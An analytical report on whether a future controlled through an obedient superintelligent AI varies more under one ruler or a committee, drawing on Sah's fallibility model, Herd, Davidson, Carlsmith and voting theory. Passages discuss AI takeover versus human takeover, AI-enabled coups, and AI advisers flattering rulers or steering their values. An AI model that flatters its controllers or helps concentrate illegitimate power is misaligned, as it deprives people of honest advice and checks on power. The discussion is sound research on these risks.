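# One ruler's values or a committee's: which gives the wider range of futures

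## The question and how to measure a range of outcomes

Artificial intelligence may one day let one person, or a handful of people, run an economy, an army and a state with little help from anyone else. Most writing on this prospect is about how it could happen and how to stop it. The narrower question here is whether, once power is concentrated, the future varies more when it depends on one person's preferences than when several people combine theirs by voting, bargaining or trading.

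In this report, an AI is aligned if it does what its controllers intend, whether or not their intentions are good. In one case the controller is a single ruler whom nobody else can overrule or remove. In the other, a committee of perhaps five to twenty-five people controls the same AI and must decide together what it does. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes an invented scenario with such a committee, in which the US government puts all American AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives, and one company secures three of the nine seats.

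There is some truth in the usual intuition favouring a committee, which is that a lone ruler might turn out to be very good or very cruel, while nine people deciding together would presumably land somewhere in between. The intuition combines several claims that can be true or false separately, and it depends on a particular assumption about what the nine people share.

### One shared system or several rival ones

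When a committee of twelve people shares one AI, a member who wants something monstrous has to get the others to agree or find a way around them. That member wouldn't need the others' agreement if each of the twelve owned a separate AI.

Suppose one person in a hundred would do something catastrophic if able to. A single ruler then carries a 1% risk, while twenty independent owners who can each act alone carry a risk of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A committee of twenty is just as likely to include such a person, but whether that person can cause a catastrophe depends on how the committee makes decisions. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models such people as "destroyers", who would wreck most of the value in the universe if they could. One destroyer reduces the total value to zero, so each added power-holder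 raises the risk. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one actor could do so much damage unaided. On a committee that shares one system, no member can do so as long as the arrangement holds.

Arguments about separate AI systems are often presented as arguments for a single ruler. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence), holds that the fewer people who control such systems at first, the better, because rival owners could each invent new weapons or build a stronger AI, the first to strike might win, and only near-total surveillance could prevent this. That reasoning doesn't apply to a committee that shares one system. In a footnote, Herd prefers a small cooperative group to a lone ruler, because roughly averaging the members' desires would remove most of the risk of truly horrible values, provided that members could gain nothing by fighting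 among themselves. The same confusion arose in Herd's exchange with the pseudonymous cousin_it, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, and Herd concluded afterwards that they had largely been making separate points.

80,000 Hours lists some benefits of concentrated power that both a single ruler and a committee with one system get. A sole developer has no competitor to race, so it has less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer actors have access to dangerous technology such as bioweapons.

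A committee can become a set of rivals if a member secretly copies the system, or leaves for another star with enough equipment to do as they please. The 18% calculation then applies.

### Rulers who need nobody

Earlier rulers, even those with formally absolute power, had to keep other people working for them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that this need spreads power through a society. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can stall. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and that leaders of undertakings that large have to persuade their workers that the work is at least tolerable. AI systems loyal to one person could fill all of these roles, and the ruler could then do without human workers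 even if they went on strike.

Death also limited how long each ruler's values could shape a country. A country that has ten rulers over two centuries gets something like the average of the ten, because the good and bad ones partly offset each other. 80,000 Hours argues that a government of AI systems could preserve a dead leader's values permanently, and that a single world power would face no outside enemy able to bring it down. The outcome under a permanent regime would depend on a single draw from the pool of possible rulers, with no later ruler to offset it.

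But the old constraints also pushed rulers towards brutality. The essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what a person would want after thinking everything through) attributes much apparent evil in leaders to the demands of holding power with a small coalition, which include buying off cronies and crushing rivals. Herd similarly argues that rulers mistreated people to extract their labour, take their land or forestall revolt. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of those reasons, so the treatment of subjects would depend entirely on the ruler's preferences. Both essays offer this as reassurance, and they may be right about the average ruler, but it is less reassuring about the range of outcomes. Circumstances used to make very different rulers behave similarly, and without that pressure their differences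 matter more.

An AI does not have to obey so completely. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Unlike an AI aligned only to its controllers' intentions, a model that reliably behaved this way would restore part of the old limit.

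### Average, variance and tails

We can compare ranges of outcomes by assigning a number to each possible future. Zero stands for a universe with nothing good or bad in it, positive numbers for futures worth having, and negative numbers for futures worse than an empty universe. People with different moral views would assign different numbers, which is a difficulty, but the definitions work with any one consistent set.

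The average, or expected value, is the sum of the values of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The outcome spread is how widely those values differ, given uncertainty about who will hold power and what they will want. Its standard measure is variance, the probability-weighted average of each value's squared distance from the expected value. The tails are the far ends of the distribution, which contain the very bad and very good futures. A tail is fatter when it holds more of the probability.

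Here are three invented prospects.

| Prospect | Possible outcomes | Average | Variance | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 or 60, at even odds | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 51 (99% chance) or −49 (1% chance) | 50 | 99 | −49 |
| C | 49 (99% chance) or 149 (1% chance) | 50 | 99 | 49 |

A and B have the same average, and A has a slightly larger variance. But A guarantees a future worth at least 40, while B has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a future worth less than nothing. C is the mirror image of B, with a small chance of an extremely good future and very little downside. B and C have the same average and variance, so those two measures alone are not enough to tell them apart.

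One-person rule therefore raises three separate questions: whether the spread of outcomes is wider, whether the worst tail is fatter, and whether the average is lower. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. Subtracting 20 from both outcomes in A lowers the average to 30 but leaves the variance at 100. Moving from A to B makes the worst tail much fatter without increasing the variance. Replacing a guaranteed 50 with C widens the spread but lowers the worst case by only one point.

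Much of the disagreement about concentrated power comes from people answering different questions on this list. 80,000 Hours warns of atrocities by a small group with unchecked power, which is a claim about the worst tail. It also worries that even an enlightened ruling caste might miss out on really good futures, which concerns the upper tail and the average. Herd is unusually explicit about the difference, writing of a highly competent and well-informed dictatorship that "the risks are in the tails and not the average."

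### Sah's conjecture and its descendants

The claim about spread comes directly from an economics paper, Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991). It considers a society whose fortunes depend on "preceptors", people with significant authority over it, such as political leaders, planners and elite bureaucrats. All preceptors make mistakes, some more than others, and nobody can observe much of the difference before they take office. A society is more centralized when it has fewer preceptors.

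Sah explained the consequence with an analogy from investment. A country divides its wealth equally among randomly chosen managers, who act independently and whose chances of a good return depend on their ability. The analogy assumes that handling a larger sum makes a manager do no better or worse. Future wealth has the same mean with one manager as with many, but it is more volatile with one because the good and bad results of many managers partly cancel. If a lone manager's return has a variance of 100, an equal split among *n* independent managers of the same kind has a variance of 100/*n*, which is 20 with five managers and 4 with twenty-five. Most of the reduction comes from the first few managers added, which is encouraging for small committees if the analogy holds.

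Sah notes that centralized societies can do very well or very badly, citing Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Park Chung Hee's South Korea as successes and Idi Amin's Uganda as a failure. Centralized and decentralized societies have the same average performance in Sah's simplified model, but Sah does not claim that they do in reality. The article also describes one way a wide spread can lower the average over time. If an economy's performance collapses once its accumulated capital falls below some threshold, one bad dictator can do enough harm in a few periods to hamper the society for many more.

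Applying the conjecture to AI changes two things. First, Sah's preceptors differ in ability, but a ruler with a highly capable and obedient AI can get all the ability needed from it, so only the ruler's values still vary. Second, Sah's managers never have to agree, because each runs a separate slice of the wealth, but a committee's members might have to. If they divide the future's resources in the same way, the 100/*n* arithmetic still applies, provided that their values are independent and the total value is the sum of the slices' values. They might instead vote on one policy for everybody, and a vote selects an option rather than averaging their values.

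Economists were the first to study the conjecture, starting with Almeida and Ferreira's (2002) cross-country test in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*. Writers on AI came to the subject through concern about catastrophe. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) imagined Hitler or Stalin with aligned AI and the technology to live forever. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues described how a small group might use AI to seize a state. By about September 2025, 80,000 Hours listed extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration. In 2026, Herd and cousin_it debated what the winners would do after taking power.

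Forethought came closest to redoing Sah's argument with values in place of ability. In its toy model, rare people called bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. Other rare people want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible, and everybody else is content with a good life closer to home. The value of the future is the share of distant resources that the bodhisattvas obtain. Once there are enough power-holders to include some of these rare people, adding more power-holders reduces the variance without changing the expected value, as in Sah.

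A committee is far below that size. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, as in Forethought's worked example, a single ruler has a 0.01% chance of being one and a committee of twenty has about a 0.2% chance of including one. Nearly every outcome scores zero under either arrangement. The committee has the higher average and also the higher variance, because it is more likely to produce a rare success far above the usual zero. Forethought's own estimates of the rate run from one in four to one in a million, so these figures are unreliable. Still, the example shows that a committee can have both the wider spread and the higher average.

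### Cruelty, obsession and indifference

A ruler's preferences can be extreme in several ways, and a committee that blocks one kind may let another through.

Cruelty is the wish that others suffer, for its own sake or as punishment. Althaus and Baumann collect evidence of sadism in some of the twentieth century's worst dictators. Hitler, for example, had the hanging of the 1944 assassination plotters filmed and, by Albert Speer's account, watched the film repeatedly. They concede that historians may notice such traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. *David Althaus's Shortform*, a set of brief forum posts, adds fanaticism as a second source of cruelty. A fanatic may believe it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers and may count most of humanity among them. Sadism and fanaticism call for different protection, because a sadist's colleagues are unlikely to share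 his taste for torture, while a shared ideology can be what brought a committee together. Either kind of cruelty can push the value of the outcome far below zero, and a ruler with more resources can push it further.

An eccentric preference is one that few others share and that does harm mainly by tying up resources. Forethought's examples include keeping space pristine and filling it with copies of oneself, and Herd mentions a universe left empty for the sake of solitude. A ruler with such an obsession might treat every living person kindly. The loss is everything else the resources could have supported, so the outcome's value is more likely to be near zero than negative. Other committee members will have their own plans for the same galaxies, so even selfish members have a reason to object.

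An indifferent ruler gives no weight to most of the beings affected, and need not be malicious or odd. Herd's example is a basically good person who never recognises that sentient AI systems matter morally, and 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. If the neglected beings never come into existence, the loss resembles that from an eccentric obsession. If they suffer in vast numbers as a by-product of something else, the result can be as bad as what a sadist would cause. A committee is less likely to catch indifference than any other extreme, because members object only to what strikes them as wrong. For example, a dozen Roman senators could have debated how to divide the world without anyone mentioning the slaves.

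## How one ruler's values become an outcome

The future may not match the preferences a person has when they take control of an aligned AI. The struggle for power favours some kinds of people over others. The winner no longer faces the pressures that constrained earlier rulers, and can spend a very long time reflecting, which here means revising values through thought, argument and advice. Eventually some choice becomes permanent. Each of these steps can widen or narrow the range of possible futures.

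Herd argues that the process would usually go well. He holds that most people wish others somewhat more good than ill, and that secure power removes the fear and rivalry that made past rulers behave badly. He adds that an honest and extremely capable AI would tell the ruler the truth on request, so the ruler's values would improve over decades or centuries. If one powerful person gains control of a superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they like, Herd predicts a 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome. He roughly defines a good outcome as one that its inhabitants would approve of on the whole and that thoughtful people today would mostly approve of. He puts the chance that a truly horrible person gains control and the outcome is horrible at 1 to 10%.

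Herd says he is very uncertain about these figures. They assign little probability to a mediocre future because he doubts that anyone able to have anything would settle permanently for a universe of suburbs or corporate boardrooms. Suppose a good outcome scores 100 and a very bad one −100. If the risk of the very bad outcome is 1%, the average is 98 and the variance is 396. If the risk is 10%, the average is 80 and the variance is 3,600. Two people who both accept Herd's range could therefore disagree about the variance by a factor of about nine.

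Herd prefers a small cooperative group, ideally directed by some democratic process, because a lone ruler could be terrible. He concentrates on the lone ruler partly because he expects whoever leads the race to sabotage the other projects. His opponent cousin_it expects terrible outcomes from rule by one person or a few. The two exchanged about ten rounds of revised drafts over a month and still disagreed.

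### Who ends up in charge

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he calls rough, Davidson (2025) points out that the relevant person is someone who would actually seize power. He expects such a person to be self-obsessed and to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. He writes that people vary massively in how moral they are and that the selection could be very strong. Herd thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average, since people often gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative. But he accepts that malevolent people, whom he puts at under 1% of humanity, hold more than their share of powerful positions.

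Even a moderate tendency for dangerous people to gain power matters when such people are rare. If 1% of people are cruel, and a cruel person is ten times as likely as anyone else to gain control, the chance of a cruel ruler is about 9%. This increases both the chance of the worst outcomes and the variance of outcomes overall.

Selection for who seizes power can also narrow the spread of rulers' values. Suppose moral decency follows a bell curve, and only people more than one standard deviation below average would ever seize power. Those people would average about 1.5 standard deviations below the population mean, but the variance among them would be only about a fifth of the general population's. Their rule would therefore be more predictable, because it would be consistently bad.

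Davidson draws a cutoff like this in a graph but says it isn't quite right. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. Someone could violate all three to bring about a future that most people would enjoy. So the process selects more strongly for a lack of scruples than for particular long-term goals.

Davidson mainly compares a human takeover with one by an AI acting for itself. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, partly because humans can be sadistic or vengeful. His note also gives the usual reply, that human values vary less than possible AI values. Most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, whereas an AI might care about something entirely alien. Davidson doubts that AI systems would turn out so alien. Either way, the reply doesn't help much in choosing between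 a human ruler and a human committee, because human values may be narrow compared with those of all possible minds and still include both Stalin's and a saint's.

### When kindness costs almost nothing

Herd's optimistic estimates require the typical ruler to care only slightly about strangers. His main example is late Russian serfdom. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing financial ruin. Herd takes this as a sign that the nobles cared a little about others' welfare. He says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models, so the example illustrates his idea better than it supports it. A ruler with a superintelligence, by contrast, could make every subject richer than a king with one instruction, and slight goodwill would be enough for the ruler to give it.

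Slight ill will becomes more powerful in the same way. Two landowners who depend on their serfs' labour will both keep them fed and working, even if one wishes the serfs a little good and the other a little harm. If each landowner had a machine that supplied everything he needed, the first would make his serfs rich and the second would have no reason even to feed them, so the range of outcomes would widen. If Herd is right about human nature, most rulers wish their subjects well, which raises the average outcome but doesn't narrow the gap between the good outcomes and the bad ones.

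cousin_it doubts that most rulers would fall on the good side. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, which cousin_it takes as evidence that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power. Herd attributes Leopold's crimes to the rubber trade, and a ruler with a superintelligence would have no such motive. But cousin_it has an answer that requires neither greed nor malice. A ruler rich enough to keep some favourite creatures might not choose us, and could design new ones instead.

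Commenters on Davidson's note had a similar dispute. One thought even a dictator would want other people around, because most people want something from other humans beyond their physical needs, whether love or fear. Another replied that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, and that an uncaring dictator might well replace us with them. If so, a ruler might have no selfish reason to keep anyone else alive.

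A commenter also objected that Herd's essay described ordinary evil and then excused it. In the commenter's view, a bad person is someone who will hurt others for a small pleasure or profit, and small temptations will always exist. Herd replied that profit no longer matters when one AI can outproduce everybody. This doesn't address pleasure, and Herd himself says that sexual exploitation of serfs was probably not rare. Elsewhere he argues that a ruler who wasn't highly sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected him. This may be true of many rulers, but many historical exploiters seem not to have needed their victims' respect.

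cousin_it also argues from the present, saying that if people were as good as Herd believes, rich countries wouldn't have so much easily preventable homelessness. Herd answers that after an explosion in wealth, even 1% of the total would give everyone more than anyone has had before. cousin_it thinks that competition would consume the surplus, since an overlord who refused to spend on it would lose to one who did. That is a serious problem for several rival rulers, but a single ruler has nobody to compete with.

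### Safety and comfort

Past monarchs who lost power often risked torture and death for themselves and their families. Herd argues that a ruler freed from that danger would behave better and gradually become a better person, because circumstances shape character more than people tend to assume. He calls the psychological evidence for this indirect, and nobody has ever held power this secure.

Herd's argument about ignorance is stronger. A Soviet regional party chief once assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. Herd thinks bad management, including Mao's campaign against sparrows, has caused far more deaths under dictatorships than malice has. A competent AI could prevent such disasters. Better information and less fear would both narrow the range of futures at its bad end, by removing outcomes that the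 ruler never wanted. But a cruel ruler would also carry out cruel plans with fewer mistakes.

One commenter on the debate thought that extreme safety would more often breed complacency, because moral progress tends to come from hard work and unpleasant emotions, which people usually face only when life forces them to. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and whose mind never matures unless they request it. That child would be unlikely to grow into the best version of themselves, and the future would depend on their whims. An adult with unlimited entertainment might also put off self-improvement forever.

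Herd replied that his argument didn't require anyone's values to change, because the average person's existing values, backed by great power and intelligence, would produce good results. In his essay, however, he mainly argues that reflection, rather than a ruler's starting values, will probably determine the long-term outcome. The modest version, in which people have decent lives, requires only a little goodwill, while the ambitious version, in which the future is close to the best possible, requires personal growth. Complacency undermines only the ambitious version, so it would mainly make the very best outcomes less likely.

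Another commenter noted that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so even a safe dictator might reshape the culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed that this was a good point, but thought the simplest way to become popular would be to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could also have the AI make everyone admire him, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. Many people would consider a population engineered to adore its leader a catastrophe, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good outcome.

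### Advice from an obedient AI

Herd imagines a ruler who hears critics call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and asks the AI whether they have a point. Today's AI models flatter their users, but Herd expects that a superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if he asked it to, and he would remember having asked. Herd expects enough honest conversation to lead most people to "roughly libertarian utilitarianism". This would give everyone freedom and welfare, but it would also reserve a lot of resources for the ruler's own projects and might require everyone to celebrate a weekly holiday in his honour for the first thousand years.

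If most people did end up there, reflection would greatly narrow the range of outcomes, since very different rulers would make similar choices. cousin_it doesn't expect rulers to begin reflecting. He writes that they have always wanted yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. With a yes-man AI, a ruler could drift into a private world in which other people seem less important or less real.

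Herd concedes much of this in a footnote. He says that leaders gather flatterers, persist with bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this last habit will lead them to ask the AI for flattery too. His main text says that someone strong-willed enough to seize power is unlikely to blind themselves deliberately. The footnote is more convincing because it describes how leaders already behave.

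A well-meaning ruler also needs the right goals. cousin_it gives the example of a do-gooder with a firm religion or ideology, who might force gay people into conversion therapy or try to create a New Soviet Man. Such a ruler could listen to honest advice about methods without ever asking whether the goal was wrong.

Even honest advice can steer someone, because an adviser chooses which true things to mention. A commenter on the debate noted that one AI might keep pointing out contradictions in what the ruler says, nudging him towards a systematic moral theory. Another might tell him, correctly, that he would be happier if he took up Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. The ruler's eventual values could depend heavily on how a company happened to train its model.

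Consulting an AI has two opposite effects on the range of futures. The same AI would push any ruler in roughly the same direction, so it would matter less who came to power. But nobody knows in advance what that direction would be, and a bad one could spoil the outcome under almost any ruler. A committee that consulted the same AI would have the same problem.

### Which request comes first

Herd expects a ruler to avoid permanent commitments because they would limit his freedom. A good outcome would then seem more likely over time, since even a small daily chance that he asks for wise guidance adds up over centuries. The commenter who described the three-year-old objected that the ruler might first ask for some odd change to his own mind that would stop him from ever wanting the guidance.

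A little arithmetic shows why the order matters. Let ε be the chance on any given day that the ruler makes a request that sets off moral growth, and let δ be the chance of a request that rules it out for good. Suppose both are small and constant, and whichever request comes first settles the matter. The probability that growth comes first is then

ε / (ε + δ).

If ε is 0.1% and δ is 0.01%, growth comes first about 91% of the time, and the ruler makes either request after about two and a half years on average. If the two chances are equal, growth comes first half the time. Dividing both chances by ten makes the average wait ten times longer but doesn't change the odds. A thousand years of secure rule therefore doesn't help unless the ruler is more inclined towards growth than closing it off.

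Besides altering his own mind, a ruler could do other irreversible things, such as killing a population or erasing a culture, which Herd lists among the risks. Even if he regretted it a century later, he couldn't undo it.

Chance events during reflection add more uncertainty. *On the limits of idealized values*, another essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. One problem it raises is that there may be no single answer to what that version would value, because different ways of reflecting could lead to different values. A ruler who reads one book before another, or talks to a friend on a bad day, might end up wanting a different future. So we might not be able to predict the outcome even if we knew exactly who would rule.

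### Small differences pursued without limit

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers how far apart people's values would be after this reflection. He begins with a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky thinks the future could lose nearly all its value if an extremely powerful AI pursued a goal slightly different from ours.

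The reasoning behind this is known as extremal Goodhart. Two goals can agree in familiar situations because whatever serves one usually serves the other. A powerful agent can search through far stranger possibilities, where this may no longer be true. The option that scores highest on one goal may then score no better than a random option on the other.

Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to machines. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, while negative utilitarians care mainly about reducing suffering. The two groups can support many of the same charities, but Carlsmith suggests that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians an empty one. He argues that nobody has yet shown that similar bodies, genes and upbringings are enough to prevent such divergence.

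More reflection may not help either. People can learn from failed predictions that their beliefs about the world are false, but nothing comparable corrects a bad goal. Two people can therefore each resolve every contradiction in their values and still have very different values.

How much is lost depends partly on whether one good thing can make up for the absence of another. Suppose a ruler with 100 units of resources cares only about pleasure and uses them all on machines that produce it. A second person with fairly similar values cares equally about pleasure and contact with real people, and would have used 50 units on each. If she scores a world by averaging the two amounts, the ruler's world and her own both score 50. If she multiplies them and takes the square root, so that neither has value without the other, her own world still scores 50 but the ruler's scores zero.

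Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal, so he doesn't endorse the bleakest conclusion. Taken to its limit, the argument would imply that each of us should trust nobody with the future, including ourselves a few minutes from now. He calls the hope that selfish wants would be satisfied and leave room for more generous values a convenient hypothesis that needs evidence, but Herd relies on it when he asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone.

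The two arguments may apply to different kinds of ruler. Small errors in a ruler's idea of the good do less damage if the ruler distributes resources and lets people use them as they please, rather than trying to maximise that idea. Carlsmith's worry applies much more to a ruler who wants the whole universe to match one particular vision. Herd expects the first kind of ruler, but people who fight for absolute power often have a vision.

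### A ruler who wants an empty sky

A ruler might treat everyone on Earth well but want all other worlds to stay uninhabited, because he loves solitude and an undisturbed sky.

Reflection could remove this wish if it rested on a mistake. He might believe that distant settlements would spoil the view, and the AI could show him that they would be invisible. He might find that a million empty galaxies satisfied him as well as all of them, and let people settle the rest. Or he might care even more about the lives people could lead there, and never have noticed that the two wishes conflict. In each case he would have to raise the question himself or let the AI raise it.

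If the ruler most wants an empty universe, clear thinking gives him no obvious reason to stop wanting it. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) discusses an argument about people whose values are perfectly consistent but would seem pointless to most of us, such as counting grass or clasping hands. According to the argument, if moral truth exists independently of what anyone thinks, we have no neutral reason to believe that we see it and they don't. Assuming that we do would be like assuming we had won a lottery. The post objects to the odds in this comparison. Whether or not the objection succeeds, consistency alone wouldn't change the ruler's mind.

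Reflection could even strengthen the preference. At first, his wish for an empty sky competes with his affection for a niece who longs to explore. After years of trying to make his values fit together, he may give up the weaker one, which might be his sympathy for the niece. If he asks the AI for the best case for solitude, he will hear better arguments than his own. Herd says that secure reflection makes a person's values more coherent, and that this is very bad if the result is something others will dislike. Herd doubts that idiosyncratic and logically incoherent preferences would rule the far future, but an eccentric preference can be coherent.

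### A ruler who wants people to suffer

Suppose a ruler wants his old enemies to suffer for as long as possible. If he wants this out of fear, he may lose interest once they can no longer threaten him. If he is wrong about what they did, the AI can show him the evidence. If he is simply angry, the anger may fade, and Herd doubts that people could hold grudges for centuries. But a ruler who could alter his own mind could keep his anger from fading.

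A sadist is harder to change because he need not be mistaken about anything. Reflection would probably help only if he disliked his own sadism and asked the AI to remove it, or if a convincing imitation in which nobody suffered satisfied him. A sadist who insisted on real victims would reject the imitation. *Moral lottery* also includes an "ideally coherent Caligula", and Herd accepts that such a person is possible, writing that some people really would prefer others to suffer and that this preference can survive reflection.

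Many cruel people also feel some shame, and making their values consistent could remove the shame and leave the cruelty. Others believe their victims deserve the cruelty, and an obedient AI could help them keep believing it. One commenter on the debate parodied this kind of belief by imagining a world run by good people, with "incentives" instead of torture. If the incentives made bad people's lives hell, the bad people would have freely chosen that. The commenter then asked a future AI to rephrase the idea so that it felt good.

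Herd answered that the incentives needn't be painful, because better behaviour could bring more enjoyment. Then he wondered whether anyone should be designing incentives to change people at all. He added that if the commenter had been imitating a bad person who wanted to feel like a good one, Herd's reply was exactly what that person's AI would say.

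## Division, voting and vetoes: what each rule does with an extreme member

A seven-member committee that includes one sadist might give him a share of the world, outvote him, or discover that he has already used the AI without asking the others. The result depends on the decision rule, the procedure that turns the members' preferences into one outcome.

Suppose a committee has seven members whose values are independent of one another, and each has a 2% chance of having a cruel preference that outweighs everything else they want. The 2% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate among people likely to hold this kind of power. With a single ruler from the same pool, there is a 2% chance that someone with such a preference controls all of the future's resources.

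### Dividing the resources

The simplest arrangement gives each of the seven members control of a seventh of the resources. The chance that at least one member is cruel is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, which is more than six times the chance that a single ruler is cruel. But usually only one member would be cruel, and that member would control only a seventh of the resources. The expected share under cruel control is 2% either way. All the resources would be under cruel control only if all seven members were cruel, which has a chance of about 1 in 780 billion.

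Division replaces a small chance that a cruel person controls everything with a larger chance that one controls a share. If suffering grows in proportion to the resources used to cause it, the expected amount stays the same. Still, a seventh of the reachable universe would be enough to create far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

Sah's arithmetic for independent managers covers this committee, but members of a real one would usually resemble each other to some degree. Let σ² be the variance in the future's value under one randomly chosen ruler. Let ρ be the value correlation, which is 0 if one member's values tell us nothing about another's and 1 if all members hold the same values. To find the variance of the average of *N* members' values, start with their sum. Its variance contains *N* terms of σ², one for each member, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered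 pair of members. Dividing by *N*² gives

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

With seven independent members, the variance is a seventh of a single ruler's. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the outcomes, is 38% of a single ruler's. If the correlation between members, ρ, is 0.5, it is 76%. Even an infinitely large committee would only bring that down to 71%, because adding members cancels out their individual quirks but not what they have in common.

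The formula applies to any process whose result is an average of the members' values. It no longer applies to division if one member uses his slice to build a weapon that threatens the other six, because the total value is then not the sum of the slices' values.

### The member in the middle

Voting works differently because the committee chooses one policy for everybody. Suppose a cruel plan needs four of the seven votes, and every member who isn't cruel votes against it. The chance that at least four members are cruel is about 1 in 190,000. Nearly all of that is the chance of exactly four, 35 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98³, where 35 is the number of ways to choose four members from seven.

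This is much lower than 2%, but it depends heavily on the members being independent of one another. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that all seven came from the same cruel movement would be about 190 times the chance of four cruel members turning up by coincidence.

The same arithmetic applies to extremely good members. If each member has a 2% chance of being a saint whose plans nobody else would support, then under division there is a 13% chance that at least one saint gets a seventh of the world. Under majority vote, the saints almost never get anything. Voting makes both extremely bad and extremely good futures less likely, so people who mainly hope for an extraordinarily good future have a reason to prefer division.

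The economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why majority votes favour the middle. His theorem covers choices that can be placed along a line, such as how much to spend or how long a prison sentence should be. It assumes that voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The median voter has as many voters on one side as on the other, and under these conditions that voter's favourite beats or ties every other option.

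Vlek (2009) sets out the proof in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on Black's paper. Suppose our committee has to decide what percentage of the reachable galaxies to leave empty, and the members' favourite figures are 2, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 18. The members who want 2, 5, 8 and 10 all prefer 10 to any higher figure, and those who want 10, 12, 15 and 18 all prefer it to any lower one. Each group is a majority, so 10 beats every other figure.

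If someone who loves solitude and wants 100 replaces the member who wants 18, the committee still chooses 10, because the newcomer, like his predecessor, is only one vote on the high side. But the average of the seven figures rises from 10 to about 22.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. In the original committee, the member who wants 18 could claim to want 74, and the average would be exactly 18. She would gain nothing by exaggerating in a majority vote, because she already counts as one person who wants more than 10.

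A median isn't always steadier than an average, though. If members' values follow a bell curve, the median of seven independent members has a standard deviation about 46% as large as a single ruler's, compared with 38% for the average. The median is steadier when most people are fairly similar and a few are wildly different, which is probably closer to how cruel and eccentric preferences are distributed.

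### Several issues and a clever chair

A committee in charge of the future would have to decide all at once how much of space to settle, whom to punish and how to treat AI systems. The options can't be arranged along a single scale, so there may be none that beats every other in a majority vote. Black thought this was "by no means exceptional". One majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X, so each option loses to another.

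In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that if members judge each option by its distance from their ideal on two or more issues, majority voting almost always produces a cycle that includes every possible policy. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. Someone who controls which proposals come up, and in what order, can therefore lead a committee through a series of majority votes from almost any policy to almost any other, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

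McKelvey's voters are naive because they vote on each proposal as if it were the last. Shepsle and Weingast later found that voters who look ahead can limit a chair who has to announce all her proposals in advance, but a chair usually doesn't have to. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing how the previous vote went. Its example has four policies, a chair and three voters, with these preferences.

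| | Favourite | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Policy Z is in force at the start, and all three voters prefer it to W, the chair's favourite. The chair has three rounds of voting, and the policy in force after the third becomes final. She proposes Y, then X, then W, and wins every vote.

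The reason is easiest to see by working backward. In the last round X is in force, and W passes because voters 1 and 3 prefer it to X. In the second round Y is in force, and the voters know that accepting X will lead to W. If they reject X, the chair will propose it again in the last round, and it will pass because voters 1 and 2 prefer it to Y. The voters are therefore choosing between W and X, so voters 1 and 3 accept X to get W. In the first round, accepting Y leads to X and then W, while rejecting it leaves the chair two rounds to get from Z to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y.

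All three voters understand the chair's whole plan, yet they end up with a policy that each likes less than the one they started with. They could stop her by agreeing to reject everything she proposes, but the model doesn't let them make binding promises. A committee whose AI could enforce such a promise would be better able to stop its chair.

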